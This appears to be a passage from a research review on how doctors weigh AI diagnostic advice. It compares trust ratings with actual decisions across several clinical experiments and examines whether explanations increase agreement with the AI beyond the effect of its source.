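The requests for tests complicate the contrast further. Clinicians sent more patients without strep for a test when the AI showed accuracy figures or feature attributions, the two displays they trusted significantly less than the score. They may have chosen the AI's answer because the survey required a diagnosis, then ordered a test because they were unwilling to rely on that answer. If so, their behaviour matched their trust ratings quite well.

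The comparison between the three AI displays is cleaner because they had the same source, patients and predictions. Clinicians agreed with the AI significantly more when shown examples than when shown feature attributions (p = 0.004), although their trust ratings did not differ significantly. Nearly all of the difference came from patients without strep. For these patients, clinicians could compare the photograph with two throats that did have strep, which may have shown them what was missing. If so, the knowledge supplied by the examples would explain the difference, without clinicians having to respect the AI more. The study had no display with the AI's answer alone, so it can't show whether any of the explanations increased agreement.

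The accuracy figures described the source, but they did little to increase trust in it. By contrast, *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* found that general practitioners (GPs) had more positive attitudes towards an algorithm when they learned where it came from, how researchers had validated it and how accurate it was. But there was no evidence that the GPs became more willing to change their decisions.

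Even so, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, found that GPs gave a cancer risk calculator's advice about as much weight as their own judgement, on average. The direction of the advice also seems to matter. *Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection* reports that GPs in a 157-person experiment were reluctant to withhold a referral when the algorithm gave a low risk. Respect for the source can't explain this asymmetry, since the same algorithm gave both high and low scores. GPs probably worry more about missing a cancer than about making an unnecessary referral.

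### Does an explanation add anything when the source stays the same?

The heart-attack experiment by Panigutti and colleagues tested this question fairly directly. Its 28 participants gave more weight to the same AI's advice when it came with an explanation. Both screens showed the patient's past diagnoses, so the explanation added little new information about the patient.

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, later reported what looks like the same experiment with 41 participants instead of 28. The median weight of advice was 0.12 without the explanation and 0.33 with it. The larger sample makes the effect less likely to be due to chance, but this isn't an independent replication if the 41 include the original 28.

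The smaller version also offers some evidence that people defer when they lack knowledge. Participants who were less familiar with estimating the chance of a heart attack gave more weight to the bare prediction (a correlation of −0.58). The researchers tested several such correlations, so this one needs replicating.

The best evidence against an effect of explanations comes from *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. In this experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses for patients with sepsis. They saw no advice, other doctors' prescribed doses, or an AI's suggested doses with or without feature attributions. Compared with no advice, the AI's suggestion shifted the average fluid prescription by 90 millilitres an hour without attributions and by 85 with them. The shift in vasopressor dose was the same with and without attributions.

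One reason for the different results could be that the bare suggestion had already changed the intensive-care doctors' decisions a lot. In the heart-attack experiment, the bare prediction had little effect, which left more room for the explanation to change judgements. The explanations also differed, and bars showing which features mattered may not help doctors much in choosing a dose.

Explanations can probably increase agreement beyond the effect of the source. The heart-attack experiment and the arrow experiment both support this, and the strep experiment shows that the type of explanation can matter. However, all three used only correct advice, so participants may have been responding sensibly to good evidence. The chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues is more relevant to deference, because a fairly accurate written explanation made participants more likely to accept wrong advice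 from the same source. The size of this effect is uncertain.

### Why trust ratings can't show who has authority

Ratings and decisions came apart in several of these experiments, and in more than one direction:

| Comparison | Ratings | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Human label compared with AI label, radiologists in *Do as AI say* | Higher for the human | No significant difference |
| AI label compared with human label, all physicians in Gaube and colleagues' study | No significant difference | More agreement with the AI when there were no arrows |
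| Explanation compared with none, Panigutti and colleagues | No significant difference in trust | More weight on the advice |
| Information about the algorithm compared with none, *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* | More positive attitudes | No evidence of a greater willingness to change |

From ratings alone, researchers would have concluded that the label mattered in 2021 but not in 2023, the opposite of what the decisions suggest.

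Part of the problem is that doctors rate the system in general but make decisions about individual patients. A doctor who thinks poorly of a system can still agree with it about a broken rib because she can see the break on the X-ray herself.

Ratings also depend on what people have recently seen. Gaube and colleagues compared ratings of correct advice shown without arrows in their two studies. Physicians rated the AI's advice 4.96 out of 7 in the first study, where they also saw wrong advice, and 5.28 in the second, where they didn't. They rated the human adviser's advice almost the same in both, at 5.28 and 5.26. Physicians may have forgiven the human's mistakes more readily than the AI's, yet in the first study they didn't significantly change how they used the AI's advice.

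Researchers sometimes use "trust" for both reliance on advice and self-reported trust, which obscures the difference between them. Panigutti and colleagues treat weight of advice as "implicit trust", so their abstract reports that explanations increased trust, even though they found no significant increase in the questionnaire responses. Both statements are accurate under their definitions, but a reader of the abstract could easily think participants said they trusted the system more.

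Recording doctors' decisions instead of their ratings wouldn't be enough to measure authority either. When the AI correctly diagnoses a broken rib, a doctor who sees the break and one who copies the diagnosis without looking give the same answer. Testing them with wrong advice that both could have caught would help to tell them apart.
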